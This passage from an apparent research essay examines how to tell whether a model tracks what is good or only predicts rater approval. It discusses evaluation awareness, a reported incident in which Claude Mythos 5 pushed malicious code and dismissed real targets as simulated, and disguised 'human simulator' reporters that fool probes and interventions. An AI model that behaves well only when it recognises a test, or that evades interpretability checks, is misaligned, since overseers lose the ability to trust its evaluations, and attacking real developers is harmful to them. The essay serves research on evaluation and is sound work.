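Recognition weakens good results more than bad ones. Suppose again that either kind of model slips in 10% of cases, and that an approval-predicting model recognizes a share $r$ of the cases as tests and then aims for the good answer. The likelihood ratios are

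$$\text{good answer, for goodness-tracking: } \frac{0.9}{0.9r + 0.1(1-r)}, \qquad \text{approved wrong answer, for approval-prediction: } \frac{0.1r + 0.9(1-r)}{0.1}.$$

If the model recognizes none of the cases, a good answer and a wrong answer each have a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. If it recognizes half of them, the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1 for a good answer and 5 to 1 for a wrong one. At 90% recognition, the ratios are 1.1 to 1 and 1.8 to 1.

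In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. In simulated replays, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

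Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated was the cause. Either would lead to fewer attacks in a replay. In a separate assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

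If a model copies a rater's known mistake, exploits a held-back planted error or gives in to a mistaken user, that is still evidence that it doesn't track what is good. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a capable model can recognize a popular misconception as a trick question, or a user's wrong opinion as a test for sycophancy.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters least when researchers compare how feedback from different raters changes a model, because the model is right to expect those raters during training. It matters most when the prompt describes an evaluator, because the model can tailor its answers to that description.

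The contrastive experiments with implanted beliefs could overstate or understate the gap between the two copies. A model that suspects a coding task is a test might pay more attention to its grader than usual, which would exaggerate the gap. If both copies recognized the promise-breaking task as a test of honesty, they might both keep the promise, and the gap would disappear.

Consistency checks are somewhat harder to fool. To fool one, a model that sees only one version of a question has to realize that the test is about the wording, and then give the answer it would have given to the other version. Probes and interventions don't rely on the model's cooperation in the same way, but the model's activations during a test may differ from those in real use. Records of real use avoid this problem, but nobody has an answer key for them.

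The best remedy so far is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay earlier conversations with a new model and examine how it responds. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for deliberately challenging prompts. Experimenters could adapt this method by changing only the user's opinion or what the reviewer will check in a real conversation. Someone would still have to judge the replies, so the evaluator regress would remain.

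### Human simulators in disguise

Looking inside the model might not avoid these two problems, and the Alignment Research Center's review mostly lists reasons why. Many of the proposals it covers look for a property that should distinguish an honest direct translator from a human simulator. For each of these proposals, the review describes a bad reporter that would pass the test.

**Sensitivity.** A translator's answers depend on what the AI knows about a theft, while a simulator's depend only on what the video shows. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state. But a simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the many situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state for reasons unrelated to the theft.

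A reporter that simulates human judgment contains a model of that judgment, so it should be easy to adapt to other predictions about people. Developers could penalize any reporter that adapts easily. A simulator with scrambled internal workings would escape this penalty. It would give the same answers, but adapting it would be no easier than building a predictor of people from scratch.

Developers could test for continuity by penalizing answers that change suddenly when the AI's internal state has barely changed. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, putting a screen in front of the camera faster each time until it goes up between two frames. The translator reports a theft every time, while the simulator switches to "safe" once the screen is too fast to see. However, the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" barely alters the text but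 greatly changes the meaning. An honest translator's answers would then change suddenly too.

**Intervention.** This counterexample applies most directly to steering and to copying activations. Developers find the smallest edit to the AI's internal state that changes the reporter's answer to "the diamond is gone", rerun the later computations, and check whether its answers to further questions are consistent. A disguised simulator could use one small part of the state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the simulator outputs what a person would believe. If the signal has been edited, it predicts how a person would answer if they supposed the diamond was gone. Changing the signal takes only a tiny edit, so the developers' search finds that edit first, and every follow-up answer is consistent.

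Researchers might edit a coding model so that it represents the four-line patch as working on every order. If the model had this kind of disguise, it could submit the patch in response to the edit itself and so appear to track what is good.

These are arguments that such a reporter could exist, and they rest on pessimistic assumptions. The main one is that simulating people is so much simpler than translating honestly that a simulator with a disguise added is still simpler. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like the signal trick. Most of the proposals also make the test part of the training objective, which selects for whatever passes. If researchers run a test once, on a finished model that never trained against it, a disguise would have to arise by accident or through deliberate concealment by the model. That is a good reason to keep the tests out of training. Discarding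 models that fail and retraining until one passes would also select for passing the test, only more slowly.

### Earlier checkpoints and restricted raters

Researchers could test a model early in training, before it can predict its raters well or recognize an experiment. One of the prize-winning proposals applies this idea by training a series of reporters for increasingly capable AIs and keeping each reporter close to the one before. For a simple enough AI, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter might then need only a small change.

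The counterexample is an AI that acquires a new way of predicting the world. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. An AI might start by computing every cell and later also learn to track the moving shapes called gliders. Its reporter would then need a second translator, but a human simulator for the new part could be easier to add. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the AI represents them.

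An early test therefore can't establish how the finished model will behave. The o3 checkpoints showed a disposition changing during training, as the gap in the grader's favor grew. Early checkpoints are more useful as a baseline. If researchers run the same test throughout training, they should be suspicious of a sudden improvement that coincides with the model becoming more aware of tests.

Restricting the raters works however capable the model is, provided the researchers keep the information they hide. The researchers can give raters three minutes or half of the log, train the model on those ratings, and score it using everything they know. This reliably produces disagreement cases, but these raters are wrong because they lack information, whereas the best experts are more likely to be wrong because they share a misconception. A capable model would also imitate raters' errors more easily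 than today's models do. It might also infer that the researchers have the full log, and predict their judgments instead of the raters'.

### Later outcomes and machine-checked proofs

The regress depends on the answer key coming from an evaluator, but sometimes later events can supply the key. Suppose researchers ask how many of next month's refund orders will have the wrong total after the sixty-line fix. The programmer expects none, but the overwriting fault will make six wrong. A model that predicts the programmer's approval answers none, and a model that tracks the truth and has found the fault answers about six. At the end of the month, the customers' bank records show which answer was right, even though nobody knew of the fault when the researchers asked.

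For a forecasting test to work, the model must predict that people will rate the forecast before the outcome is known, since otherwise the approved forecast is the correct one. The outcome must also be hard to fake. The Alignment Research Center points out that a human simulator may already predict all the future video. If the thief's photograph of the diamond stays in front of the lens, the simulator correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond tomorrow but still reports that the diamond is safe.

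Machine-checked proofs can settle some questions faster. A mathematician or a model writes every step in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows, however persuasive or obscure people find it. These proofs can now be long and complex. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

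An experiment could collect a model's informal answers to open mathematical questions, ask mathematicians which answers they prefer, and then search for formal proofs. When a proof contradicts the preferred answer, it reveals a difference between truth and approval that no human evaluator could have identified. The proof checker's results must stay out of the model's reward, or truth and approval would coincide again. People must also confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and a model could exploit any mistake they make.

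| Design | How a smarter model confounds it | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rater errors | It exploits them only when it expects no test | Hold back some errors and look for them in realistic work |
| Cases where raters are known to be wrong | It answers as the best available evaluator would | Score with later outcomes or machine-checked proofs |
| Changed user opinion or expertise | It recognizes a test for sycophancy | Replay real conversations with only that detail changed |
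| Less and better informed evaluators | It predicts the better informed one | Restrict the training raters and score with facts neither evaluator had |
| Changed beliefs about the grader | It doubts the implanted belief or reacts to the test | Compare opposite beliefs at many checkpoints, on tasks taken from real use |
| Consistency checks | It has a coherent model of mistaken raters | Add related questions that outcomes will settle |
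| Observation of frontier models | It behaves well wherever it expects review | Compare tests with records of real use |
| Probes for truth and approval | Nobody can label the cases where all evaluators are wrong | Test the probe on facts established after the model answered |
| Steering and ablation | It reacts to the edit itself | Copy activations from natural runs and keep the test out of training |

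### Why outcomes and proofs leave goodness open

Forecasts and proofs provide answer keys for questions of fact. A forecast can settle how many customers will complain if the shop installs a quick fix today instead of waiting a week for a complete one, but not how many complaints the shop should accept to avoid a week's delay. A proof can establish that a program does what its specification requires, but it would be just as valid if the specification required unfair treatment of customers.

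Researchers could ask the owner a year later whether the quick fix was the right decision. The owner would know more by then, as the customers in the hindsight experiment did. But the owner would be giving another judgment, and a model could have chosen its advice by predicting that judgment. For questions of value, later feedback therefore adds another evaluator, whereas the bank records gave the researchers an answer that didn't depend on anyone's approval.
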